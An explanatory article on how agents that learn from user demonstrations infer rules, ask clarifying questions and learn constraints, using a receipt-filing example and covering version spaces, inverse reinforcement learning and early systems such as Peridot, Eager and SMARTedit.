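# How users check and correct what an agent has inferred from their demonstrations

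## Why a demonstration does not settle what the user wants

In programming by demonstration, a user performs a task, and software turns the recorded performance, called the demonstration, into a program that should handle similar tasks on its own. Lieberman, in the *Introduction* to the collection *Your Wish Is My Command*, contrasts this with an ordinary macro, which replays exactly the steps it recorded and fails when a detail of the context changes. When the user supplies only inputs and the expected outputs, the method is usually called programming by example, although many writers treat the two names as synonyms. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, first for desktop software and later also for robots. Language-model agents now learn from screen recordings too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer recording features.

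Lieberman calls generalisation the central problem of the field. The software has to infer which details of the example matter and which are accidental, and the user needs a way to see what it inferred and change it. Even a small office task shows this difficulty.

### One receipt, four rules

An agent watches a user process a receipt for a 40-dollar taxi ride, which a firm called City Cabs emailed on a Tuesday. The user files it in the "Travel" folder, renames the file with the date and the amount, and leaves the "Send for approval" box unchecked. The user then tells the agent to handle other receipts the same way.

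The agent needs an inferred rule, a general account of the task that covers what to do, when to do it and what to avoid. The recording clearly shows the three actions, but not which receipts they apply to. At least four answers fit: every taxi receipt, every receipt under 50 dollars, everything from City Cabs, or everything that arrived that Tuesday. These answers lead to different results for two receipts from the following week.

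| Inferred rule | 85-dollar ride with City Cabs | 30-dollar ride with another taxi firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every taxi receipt | Travel, no approval | Travel, no approval |
| Every receipt under 50 dollars | Leave alone | Travel, no approval |
| Everything from City Cabs | Travel, no approval | Leave alone |
| Everything from that Tuesday | Leave alone | Leave alone |

No two rows match, so the user's answers on these two receipts would single out one of the four rules. A clarifying question is one that an agent picks because the answer depends on which of the remaining rules is correct.

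The four rules are far from a full list, because the folder may depend on one feature of the receipt and the box on another. Suppose the user's employer requires approval for anything above 50 dollars. The 85-dollar ride then belongs in Travel with the box ticked, a combination that no row of the table gives. If the folder, the file name and the box can each depend on any one of the four features, a single filing fits 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and realistic tasks allow many more. The candidate set is all the rules that the agent can represent and that fit the demonstrations so far. The glossary by Myers, Smith and colleagues gives the machine-learning term, "version space". If an agent cannot represent amounts of money, its candidate set has no rule about a 50-dollar limit, so no answer from the user can select one.

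"Every taxi receipt" is a wrong generalisation for this user because it reproduces the demonstration perfectly but departs from the user's intent in another case. In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers distinguishes systems that guess by the fact that they can propose an incorrect action even when the user, as here, has made no mistake.

Halbert's *SmallStar*, an account of a programmable office desktop from the early 1980s, gives an older version of the same puzzle. A folder holds A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and the user deletes A.BAS and A1.BAS. The user could be deleting every file whose name ends in ".BAS", every file whose name begins with "A", or only files that meet both conditions. Halbert attributes the ambiguity to the user selecting the files mentally, so that the system receives only the result.

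General knowledge fills some of the gap. A capable agent will guess that taxis count as travel, but it cannot guess an employer's approval limit. Expense forms also differ between organisations, which *OS-Marathon* (2026) gives as a reason to teach agents by demonstration. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current agents on 160 computer and robot tasks with deliberately arbitrary rules, given either as text or as a video of someone applying them. Agents learned equally well from both when the rule was visible in the final result, as with a format or an arrangement. When the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select or which procedure to follow, agents did 4.5 to 9.6 percentage points better with text. Physical tasks leave similar gaps. In an example from *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a finished drawing does not determine the order or direction of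 the strokes. Someone also has to specify whether the robot must use a particular object or may use another that serves the same purpose.

### What the user left undone

The empty approval box is the hardest part of the demonstration to interpret. A constraint is the part of an inferred rule that states what must never happen or must always hold, such as "never skip approval above 50 dollars". The user followed that constraint throughout, but the recording doesn't show it.

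A recording contains an event for each action the user takes but nothing for the actions they leave out. If the user leaves the approval box on a travel request empty, it may be because the amount was small, they can approve their own travel, a manager had already agreed, or they overlooked the box. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, note that it is difficult to demonstrate choosing an object because it is not red. They also describe demonstrations that lack a necessary step. A user who wants bold italic text will press only the italic button if the text is already bold, so the program never learns to make text bold.

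Robotics researchers can infer rules from what a demonstrator doesn't do, but they need a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour and stands in for what the demonstrator wants. Software uses the formula to compute the highest-scoring behaviour and compares it with what the demonstrator did. High-scoring actions that the demonstrator passed up are probably forbidden. For example, a cook's detour around a stack of plates suggests that the direct path is off limits.

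Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call learning constraints from demonstrations an ill-posed problem. If two constraints differ only in situations the expert never entered, the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either. Earlier methods often forbade everything the expert had not done. Kim, Swamy and colleagues instead use demonstrations of many different tasks that share the same constraint. This helps, but their condition for recovering the constraint exactly is to have as many distinct expert policies (complete ways of behaving) as there are state-action pairs, or 400 in a toy world with 100 states and four actions. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already analysed which part of an unsafe region can be learned from safe demonstrations.

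The 40-dollar receipt provides little information about the approval limit. The limit can be written as the constraint c(x) ≤ 0, where c(x) is the amount minus 50 for any receipt filed without approval. The optimality conditions that many of these methods use attach a multiplier λ to the constraint, which measures how strongly it affects the expert's choice, and require that λ · c(x) = 0. At 40 dollars, c(x) is −10, so λ must be zero. The limit did not affect the choice, and the demonstration would have looked the same without it. A demonstration in which the user ticks the approval box for an 85-dollar ride and accepts the delay would be much more informative.

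*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns constraints from safe demonstrations alone. It generates alternatives close to the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats them as likely violations. The main version still assumes that the reward function is known. An office agent rarely has one, because nobody has written down how much the user minds waiting for approval.

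### Where a user can step in

The user's earliest opportunity to clarify the goal is before recording, by stating it in words. "Small taxi rides go to Travel" rules out the sender and the day as criteria, though it leaves "small" undefined. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) present PUMICE, a phone agent that has the user first describe the task and its conditions, then resolves vague concepts through conversation and demonstration. They had found that people often give vague instructions, especially when stating conditions. Even so, in the evaluation of *Dango* (2025), a data-cleaning assistant, significantly more participants preferred natural language to demonstrations for expressing what they meant.

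After recording, the user can edit the inferred rule itself. SmallStar displayed each program as readable text and let the user change the reason for choosing an item, for example from "the document named Treaty" to "the first document in the folder". *UI-Mate* (2026) drafts a workflow from a screen recording and lets the user revise the draft before attaching it to a task. Other agents keep what they learned in a skill file. This is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a language-model agent loads to repeat the task. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes software that writes such files from recordings. Its automatic checks cover how the file is structured and whether the agent writing it used the required tools, but they do not establish that the skill is correct.

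A preview shows the user effects before they happen. For the receipts, it might list the next ten, each with its proposed folder, new name and approval status. Eager, an early system that automated repetitive work, previewed the next step by highlighting where it predicted the user would click.

Users can watch a run and interrupt it. UI-Mate shows progress through the workflow. *DiLogics* (2023), a web automation tool, lets users keep refining their intent while the automation runs.

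The last opportunity to check what the agent inferred comes after a failure. When Sugilite, a phone system that appears in *Privacy-Preserving Script Sharing in GUI-based Programming-by-Demonstration Systems* (2020), cannot find the button it needs, it compares the current screen with one saved from the demonstration to check whether the phone is on the right screen. A stalled run gives the user a reason to look, but a wrong generalisation usually does not. The 85-dollar ride ends up in Travel under a new name, and the run finishes without an error message.

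### Approving an outcome and approving a rule

Users respond to what they see in two main ways. They confirm an inferred rule or a proposed action by accepting it. They correct the agent by changing the rule, or by giving a new example, label or physical push that changes what the agent has learned.

How much an agent learns from a confirmation depends on what the user confirmed. If the agent shows the 40-dollar receipt in Travel and the user clicks "Correct", the user has approved an outcome that all four rules produce, so the agent cannot rule any of them out. If the user instead approves the sentence "file every taxi receipt under Travel without approval", that also covers the 85-dollar ride, whether or not the user thought of such a ride while reading.

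AI models reach the right answer through the wrong rule often enough for researchers to measure it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation from a few example grids of colours and applies it to a new grid. They also asked each model to write down its rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colours, sorted their code numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 relied on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough because people saw pictures while o3 saw numbers, and the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the human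 rules. The models tested also date from 2025.

Liu and colleagues ran a more recent test on 13 easy computer tasks that agents learned from video. On the same case shown in the video, the four weaker agents succeeded 84.6% of the time on average. On a new case that followed the same rule, they succeeded only 46.2% of the time, so much of their earlier success came from repeating the actions they had seen. The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fell from 100% to 92.3% and 84.6% respectively, a difference of only one and two tasks out of 13. Success at repeating a demonstration is evidently better evidence of learning in some agents than in others.

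A user who approves an accurate rule still has reason to check the results, because an agent can have the right rule and carry it out badly. GPT-6 Astra picked the correct rule in 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about computer tasks but completed 57.7% of the matching runs. With a simulated robot, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%.

### What studies can measure

In an audit, a user tries to judge whether an inferred rule will work as intended on cases that nobody demonstrated. Researchers can count the wrong rules that users notice and the faults they repair. They can also test the final rule on new cases, record how much time and how many questions the audit took, and ask users how confident they are. These measures often disagree.

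Noticing a fault is easier than fixing it. A user may see that the rule "every taxi receipt" is too broad and change it to "every receipt under 50 dollars", which files cheap lunches under Travel. To count the faults users notice, experimenters need to know where the faults are, so some deliberately add errors, called seeded faults, to a rule. Seeded faults make scoring simple, but people who expect to find errors may read more carefully than they would at work.

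How often a rule is right on new cases depends heavily on which cases it is tested on. If 95 of the next 100 receipts are for City Cabs rides under 50 dollars, the rule "everything from City Cabs" will get at least 95 right, but the few it gets wrong may include every ride that needed approval.

Effort matters because users abandon methods that interrupt them. An early version of SmallStar required users to state why they had chosen each item while they were recording, and Halbert dropped the requirement because it was distracting and intrusive. Users can have too little confidence in a system as well as too much. Myers reports that in tests, Eager usually inferred the right loop, but users were nervous about letting it finish the job. One problem was that Eager did not make clear when it would stop.

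Scoring an audit also requires a known right answer. Experimenters can supply one by telling participants what the rule should do, but in ordinary use the answer may not exist yet. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for this problem. It reviews 198 interactive AI systems and classifies them by six properties of the user's intent, including how directly the user expresses it, who shapes it, and what it leaves open. The receipt example shows several ways an intent can leave something open. The user has a definite approval limit but never conveyed it. The exact file name may not matter to them. They may not have decided whether an airport shuttle counts as a taxi, and may decide only on seeing one.

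The review finds that many systems store a version of the user's intent. Users can often consult or refine this version, but they can seldom use it directly, for example by applying it to other material. Systems that infer intent from behaviour rarely keep the inference in a lasting form that users can inspect and revise. Almost none distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. The review covers creative and open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and includes few demonstrations, so its findings apply to office routines only by analogy.

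Ram and colleagues propose that users should be able to correct the interpretation itself, so that the correction also applies to later outputs. Dragging the 85-dollar receipt out of Travel fixes one error, but the agent will file the receipt for next week's ride there too unless the correction also changes the rule.

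## The theory of narrowing down the intended rule

A correction is easiest to use if the agent has kept the rules it did not choose. When the user drags the 85-dollar receipt out of Travel, an agent that stored only "every taxi receipt" has to start learning again. If it had stored every rule that fits the first receipt, it could discard the rules that would have put the 85-dollar receipt in Travel and continue with the rest.

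### Keeping every rule that fits

The candidate set, or version space, comes from a language of possible rules that the designer fixes in advance. After the first example, the agent keeps each rule that turns the recorded input into the recorded output. Every later example removes the rules that contradict it. Mitchell's original 1982 formulation covered only rules that sort things into classes, such as whether a receipt counts as travel. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) extended it to rules with any kind of output and described SMARTedit, a text editor built on it.

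In their running example, a user wants to delete the comments from a web page's source code. The user moves the cursor to the first comment, which begins with "<!--", and deletes it. The cursor movement alone fits many rules. The user might be going to row 4 and column 21, moving forward 42 characters, stopping after the next "ample" (the word "sample" comes before the comment), or stopping before the next "<!--". Once the user confirms the right position for the second comment, the "ample" rule and the row and column rules no longer fit, but the "<!--" rule still does.

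Most rule languages contain too many rules to list, so SMARTedit stores them compactly. For text searches, it keeps only the longest and shortest strings that still fit, and these represent all the strings in between. It also builds complicated rules from simpler parts. The 64 candidate rules for the receipt, for example, combine four options each for the folder, the file name and the approval box. If every option for one part can go with every option for the others, the agent can store 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 options and combine them only when needed. With ten parts, it would store 40 options instead of about a million rules.

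Lau and colleagues call this an independent join, and prove that it needs only as much storage as its parts combined, plus a constant. The saving disappears when the parts depend on each other, as pasting depends on an earlier cut or copy. The designer must then either store whole combinations or accept some impossible programs among the candidates.

A standard result in learning theory gives a number of randomly drawn examples, m, that is enough to learn a rule:

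m > (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules in the language, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate on new cases, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 64 rules, a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 72 examples. The participants in Lau and colleagues' small user study did not want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. An agent therefore usually has several rules that still fit when the user stops demonstrating, and has to guess or ask.

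### Ranking the rules that remain

To guess well, the agent needs information about which rules people tend to want. SMARTedit's designers drew on experience to give text searches a higher starting probability than row and column numbers, and five-character search strings a higher one than longer or shorter strings. To predict the next cursor position, the software adds up the probabilities of the remaining rules that lead to each possible position.

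This ranking works often enough to be useful. One of the researchers demonstrated 30 test tasks, and in 18 of them SMARTedit needed only one or two repetitions to get the rest right. But in the web page example it wrongly guessed that the cursor should go at the end of the word "example", with a probability of 36%, because "ample" has the favoured five characters. The correct position came second with 26%, because "<!--" has only four. After the user chose the correct position, SMARTedit gave the right answer for the third comment a probability of 93%.

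A long run of successes does not prove the top rule is correct either. One test task was to reformat an array of numbers. After two repetitions, SMARTedit's program handled the next sixteen correctly. The nineteenth crossed the end of a row, where two remaining rules disagreed for the first time, and the wrong one ranked higher. Lau and colleagues estimated that three repetitions would have been enough if the one that crossed a row had come earlier.

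### Choosing a question

A good clarifying question brings such a case forward. To find one, the agent searches for an input on which the remaining candidates disagree. Some questions are much more useful than others. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, measure the value of a question Q by its disambiguation power:

DP(Q) = 1 − (largest |Hᵢ|) / |H|

H is the candidate set, and Hᵢ contains the candidates that remain if the user gives answer i. The formula gives the minimum share of candidates that the question removes, whatever the user answers. If three possible answers split 12 candidates into groups of 5, 4 and 3, the disambiguation power is 1 − 5/12 = 7/12. A split into 10, 1 and 1 might identify the rule immediately, but it is guaranteed to remove only two candidates, so its power is 1/6.

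The same reasoning limits how fast any agent can learn from answers. A set of n questions with k possible answers each can distinguish at most kⁿ candidates. To be sure of identifying one rule out of 64, an agent needs at least three four-way questions or six yes/no questions, and more if the questions split the candidates unevenly. Six questions is still far fewer than 72 random examples, because the agent picks cases that separate the rules. However, the question count is for identifying the rule with certainty, while the 72 examples allow a small error rate.

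A question that splits the candidates evenly may be hard to understand, so Barnaby and colleagues subtract a penalty for complexity. Their software, Socrates, searches for the question with the highest value of DP(Q) − λ · C(Q), where C(Q) reflects the number of conditions in the question and λ is the penalty for each condition. Suppose λ is 0.05. A question that splits 12 candidates 5, 4 and 3 but needs six conditions scores 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28. A yes/no question that splits them 6 and 6 with two conditions scores higher, at 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, even though it removes fewer candidates. The right value of λ depends on how well people cope with long questions, which experiments would need to measure.

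### Describing a case to the user

Earlier tools picked an existing input and had the user supply the correct output. Supplying the output becomes laborious when the most informative input is something such as a photo of a crowd. Socrates instead describes an imaginary case in words and offers a few possible outcomes.

Barnaby and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. In the photo she edits as an example, she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left. Socrates then describes a photo of three people and asks which faces should stay unblurred. In this photo, Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost, Person X is smiling and leftmost but not blonde, and Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost.

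| Candidate rule | Faces left unblurred | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who is not smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who is not blonde | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | X | None of the above |

Each answer leaves one of these four rules, so the question has a disambiguation power of 3/4 among them.

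Formally, the question consists of a precondition (a description of the input) and several outcomes (descriptions of the possible output). The outcomes must not overlap, and every candidate must produce one of them. To write the question, Socrates first finds the conditions under which each pair of candidates differs. It combines some of these into a short precondition that separates as many pairs as possible. Then it groups the candidates by what they would do in that situation, merges the groups into at most four of similar size, and looks for the shortest description that distinguishes each group from the others. A language model puts the result into plain English.

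Choosing the precondition before the outcomes makes the search manageable, but it can miss the best overall question. Both stages affect how many questions the user must answer. Using any precondition that separated two candidates roughly doubled the number of questions, and grouping candidates at random raised it by 84%.

### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Human movements are imprecise, and a wish such as "keep away from the plates" comes in degrees, so robotics researchers often replace the list of surviving rules with probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all the things the person could have done. If the person's reward function is r, the probability of choosing behaviour c is

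P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the alternatives c′, including c itself. The number β describes how reliably people choose what scores best. At β = 0 they choose at random. The robot multiplies its previous probability for each reward function by the value of this formula, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, a robot might be learning to carry a cup across a room, where the direct route crosses a rug and a longer one goes around it. Reward function A values only speed, and gives the direct route 2 points and the detour 1. Reward function B also penalises stepping on the rug, and gives the direct route 0 points and the detour 1. With β = 1, a person with A would take the detour with probability e/(e² + e) ≈ 0.27, and a person with B would take it with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing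 one detour raises the probability of B to 73%, and seeing a second raises it to 88%. As β grows, the update approaches strict elimination, in which the robot discards any reward function that would have scored another route higher than the one demonstrated.

The result depends on the alternatives in the denominator, and the robot usually has to guess what they were. If a chair was blocking the rug, the person had only one route, so the detour has a probability of 1 under both reward functions and the odds do not change. A robot that overlooks the chair will conclude that the person dislikes the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their approach has the advantage of using the same formula for corrections. It treats a push on the robot's arm as a choice among possible pushes, and switching the robot off as a choice against letting it continue.

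More demonstrations do not always identify the reward function. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a function that gives every action zero points makes all behaviour optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, under a widely used model of choice, even complete knowledge of how an expert behaves in one environment determines the reward only up to a "potential", a value attached to each situation. Roughly, a reward function can add points for entering a room and subtract them for leaving it without changing what the expert should do.

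### Inferring prohibitions from shortcuts not taken

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* turns the reasoning about the cook's detour around the plates into a calculation. The method assumes that the robot has a measure to minimize, such as route length. The software generates many routes that score lower on this measure than the demonstrated one and divides the space into cells. All the cells on a demonstrated route are safe, and each lower-scoring route must contain at least one unsafe cell.

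Suppose the demonstrator passes up a shortcut through cells 1, 2 and 3, and has already been through cells 1 and 3. Cell 2 must then be unsafe. If the shortcut also crosses a cell 4 they have never entered, at least one of cells 2 and 4 must be unsafe. The method also works with slightly inefficient demonstrators, but it learns less from them. If their routes may take up to 10% longer than the best one, an 11-minute route is evidence only that routes under 10 minutes are unsafe.

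Scobee and Sastry rank the possible prohibitions by how well they explain the behaviour. Suppose a robot's predictions, based only on the reward function, give a cook a 60% chance of walking past the stack of plates, a 30% chance of walking past the stove and a 10% chance of going the long way round. The cook goes the long way round. Banning the plates route would raise the predicted probability of that choice to 10/40, or 25%, while banning the stove route would raise it only to 10/70, or about 14%. The algorithm adds the plates ban first because it rules out the most likely route that the cook did not take.

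Banning both would raise the probability to 100%, so an algorithm with no limit on prohibitions will forbid everything the cook didn't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common remedy of preferring the smallest set of prohibitions that accounts for the behaviour.

Robots can also gather the evidence they lack. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that uses uncertainty about the constraint to choose which demonstration to generate next, and learns more accurately from far fewer demonstrations. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the robot explores by itself. A single recorded movement may fit both a sliding part and a hinged one, so the robot computes which movements would best distinguish them and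 tries those.

### Preference or prohibition

A detour may show that the shortcut is forbidden or merely that the demonstrator dislikes it. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues gives an example in which the shortest route earns 10 points and the second shortest earns 9, but the expert always takes the second. A ban on the shortest route would explain this, and so would a penalty of 1.5 points, which reduces its value to 8.5. The two explanations predict different choices if the second route earns only 8 points in a new environment. A robot that learned the ban will still take the second route, while a robot that learned the penalty will switch to the shortest route.

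For the office user, the difference would appear when waiting for approval means missing a payment deadline. An agent that learned to prefer approval might pay without it, while one that learned never to pay without approval would wait.

Many methods avoid the problem by assuming that the reward function is known. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) does so because it is difficult to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead compares people with different priorities. It assumes that they weigh goals such as speed and comfort differently but share the same prohibitions, and it looks for those prohibitions among the situations that none of them entered. If both hurried and cautious people avoid a place, a shared prohibition becomes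 more plausible, although they may all just dislike the place.

### When the intended rule is missing

Barnaby and colleagues prove that their procedure always ends with a program equivalent to the one the user intended. The proof assumes that the set of candidate programs is finite and contains the intended program, and that the user answers every question correctly. Their main experiments met both conditions by design, with software supplying the correct answers.

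Lau and Weld (1999), in *Programming by Demonstration*, show what can happen when the rule language is too limited. Their simpler learner described a repeated task as a pattern in which every slot held either a fixed value or a wildcard. In one example, a user copied the subject lines of Dan's messages into one file and everyone else's into another. The language could not express "if the message is from Dan", so after four messages the learner put a wildcard in the slot for the file. The resulting program saved every message to all the files. A second learner with a richer language found the correct rule from four repetitions.

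Richer languages make it harder to compare all the candidate rules, and they usually require more evidence. In the formula for random examples, going from 64 rules to about a million raises the number of examples required from 72 to 169.

Clarifying questions can hide the fact that the intended rule is not among the agent's candidates. Suppose Alice actually wants to leave herself and two friends, X and Y, unblurred. She can only answer "None of the above", which leaves one of the four rules in the table, "blur everyone except the leftmost person". Her answer sounds like a rejection of all the agent's candidates, but the agent treats it as support for that one. An option such as "none of these rules is right" would have to trigger a search for new candidates.

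### When candidates agree only on familiar cases

Many question-asking tools compare candidate rules on a fixed set of inputs and stop once the remaining candidates agree on all of them. If those inputs are the user's past receipts, and none is for a taxi ride of 50 dollars or more, "every taxi receipt" and "taxi receipts under 50 dollars" will select the same receipts. The tool will then not ask about an 85-dollar ride and may pick either rule.

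In tests by Barnaby and colleagues, two earlier tools found the intended program 77.5% and 76.2% of the time on tasks that transformed tables and structured data, even though every answer they received was correct. A third tool succeeded 85.5% of the time on image tasks. In most failures, the tool chose a program that matched the intended one on the fixed inputs but behaved differently on others. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks because it analyzes the conditions under which programs differ, including conditions that no fixed input meets. Its guarantee is limited for programs with loops, where it checks only a fixed number of repetitions, so the researchers confirmed the final programs by hand.

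### When one answer is wrong

If a wrong answer eliminates the intended rule, strict elimination cannot restore it. Suppose rules A and B are equally likely at first, and the user's answers are right 80% of the time. The user gives one answer that supports A and then one that supports B.

| Answers so far | Strict elimination | Probabilistic update |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B remain | A 50%, B 50% |
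| One for A | Only A remains | A 80%, B 20% |
| One for A, one for B | No rule remains | A 50%, B 50% |

With probabilities, the conflicting answers cancel out, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, and a third answer can still decide between the rules. With strict elimination, the agent finds out that something went wrong if the second answer leaves no rule, but if no conflicting answer comes, it keeps the wrong rule without warning.

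The risk of eliminating the intended rule grows with the number of questions. If each answer is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, the intended rule has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of surviving six rounds of strict elimination and a 51% chance of surviving three. Three four-way questions are therefore safer than six yes/no questions if users answer both kinds equally well. People do make mistakes on such questions, and the question format affects how many they make.

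SMARTedit has this weakness. If a user confirms a wrong guess, the program can be left with no candidate rules, and the user has to retrain it from the beginning. Lau and colleagues' framework can avoid this by giving contradicted rules a small probability instead of zero. Scobee and Sastry's method is equally strict, because it can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it. A user who once forgets to tick the approval box for an 85-dollar ride would rule out the correct limit.

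Probabilities help less when mistakes are not independent. A user who misunderstands a term may give the same wrong answer twice. An agent that treats the two answers as separate evidence will be 94% sure of the wrong rule.

### When a language model writes the rule

A language model can write a rule directly from examples without listing the alternatives. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, trained an open model to write Python programs from inputs and outputs. Their system generates many programs, discards those that fail on the examples and picks one of the rest at random. The programs that pass are a sample of the rules that fit the examples and may not include the intended one.

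On a set of text-editing problems, the chosen program handled all the new cases correctly 82% of the time, and the sample contained a correct program 88% of the time. Better ranking or perfect questions could have raised the success rate by at most six percentage points, because the system had no correct program to choose in the other 12% of problems. The model is old and current ones would do better, but a clarifying question still helps only if the right rule is in the sample. Otherwise the agent has to generate more rules, perhaps after another demonstration or an explanation in words.

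The model's training replaces SMARTedit's hand-set ranking. When Li and Ellis trained a smaller model on problems similar to the test problems, it solved 76% of the test problems, but when they trained it on an easier collection, it solved 59%. Python can express almost any office rule, including the one about Dan's messages, but the model may never propose the intended rule if the user's habits are unusual. Agreement among twenty programs from one model is also weak evidence that they match the intended rule, because all twenty may share a mistaken assumption from its training.

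An agent can combine the two approaches by having a language model propose candidates and then searching for cases where the candidates differ. Barnaby and colleagues' method lets a language-model agent write the initial candidate programs, but its guarantee then covers only those programs.

A skill file written in ordinary language is harder to handle this way. An instruction to file "small taxi rides" without approval does not determine what happens to a 45-dollar ride. That depends on how the model interprets the instruction, which may change from one run to the next. To compare two such files, the agent has to run each one several times on the same receipts, and it can find disagreements only on the receipts it tries.

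## What early system builders learned about showing inferences

After an agent ranks its candidate rules, it has to present the best one in a form the user can judge. From the 1980s to the 2000s, researchers built systems that did this in different ways and described how people reacted. Their evidence consists of case reports and small, informal trials, and the systems' designers usually reported the results themselves. The largest trial of known size had 12 participants, including those in its pilot.

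### Questions and editable sentences

Myers's *Peridot* describes a 1987 tool that let people build menus, scroll bars and other on-screen controls by drawing them. Peridot used about 50 rules to guess how the parts of a drawing were related. If the designer drew a black rectangle over a grey one, Peridot might infer that the two should always be the same size, 9 pixels apart. It presented each inference to the designer as a question in English. The designer could answer "yes", "no" or "almost", which let them correct a value such as the distance. Peridot tried other rules if the answer was "no". After a "yes", it redrew the objects immediately, and the designer could undo the change.

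Peridot's first guess about layout was right about 80% of the time, and it almost always found the right rule within three guesses. Five programmers and five non-programmers tried it for about two hours each. After an hour and a half of guided instruction, they could create a menu of their own design without help. Myers argued that Peridot's questions gave designers confidence that the software was not doing strange things without their knowledge.

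Myers and Richard McDaniel later reviewed about 15 years of such systems and reported that people tended to answer "yes" to every question, apparently because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. A user who does this with Peridot accepts a wrong rule about one time in five. If the errors are independent, a control that depends on five inferences has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being entirely right.

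Redrawing the objects reveals some mistakes, but not a wrong rule that happens to fit the example. A menu border with a fixed width looks the same as one that adjusts to the longest item, until someone adds a longer item. In an earlier survey, Myers noted that Peridot's users did not seem to mind its occasional wrong guesses. They may have been tolerant or missed some of the errors.

Marquise, which Myers, McDaniel and a colleague presented in 1993, displayed its inferences as sentences that the user could change. Users created a drawing editor by demonstrating what a person using it would do and then how the editor should respond. Marquise might infer that, in line mode, a dotted line follows the mouse and a solid line replaces it when the mouse button is released. Each choice in the sentence was an on-screen button that opened a list of alternatives, so the user could reject one part and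 keep the rest.

Myers and McDaniel report that developers found it very difficult to write sentences that were readable and still contained the right options. They also report that users who wanted to change the behaviour significantly often could not work out which button to use.

McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, suggests a reason. Choosing from a list works fairly well when a few short phrases can describe the options, but users cannot always choose reliably when the choice is nested several layers deep in a rule. In the receipt example, a button could easily change "taxi" to "train", but it is much harder to design one for "unless the amount is above 50 dollars and no manager has agreed".

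### Showing the next action

Cypher's *Eager* describes a system that ran in the background of HyperCard, a Macintosh program for building stacks of linked cards, and looked for repetition without ever asking the user anything. In one example, a user copies the subject line of each message into a numbered list. After two messages, an icon appears and Eager highlights in green what it predicts the user will select next.

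This technique, called anticipation, lets users check the inference as they work. They implicitly confirm Eager's guess by doing what it predicted, and Eager uses any other action to revise its program. Once satisfied, they can click the icon to have Eager finish the task. Cypher chose this method because a specific prediction seemed easier to understand than an abstract rule. For example, a user who has just selected buttons 1 and 2 sees button 3 turn green instead of having to read a formula for "the next button".

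Seven people who knew nothing about Eager tried three tasks each. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. Three people worked through several more steps before clicking the icon, three clicked as soon as it appeared, and one never clicked. Cypher's most striking finding was that everyone felt uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. Yet this discomfort did not always lead to checking, since the three who clicked immediately had not followed the predictions first.

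The trial led to several changes. Some participants had not realised that the icon and the green highlights were connected, so Cypher made the icon green too. Cypher also made Eager save a copy of the data before changing it, and added a mode that paused for approval before each action. Cypher had not yet tested whether these changes solved the problems.

Anticipation also shows only the next action, not when the actions will stop, and a better icon cannot fix this. In Cypher's example, a user expects a system to delete every document in a folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. Both rules produce the same actions until the folder is empty. Eager reduced this risk by stopping at the end of the first collection it was working through.

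SMARTedit, the text editor that stores its candidates using version space algebra, also showed predictions one action at a time. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues describe its controls in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*. After recording a demonstration, the user presses "Step through macro", and SMARTedit shows the most likely next action with a probability. The user can accept it, press "Try another guess" or perform the right action by hand. An early version confused people by deleting text without warning, so the developers changed it to cross out the text first.

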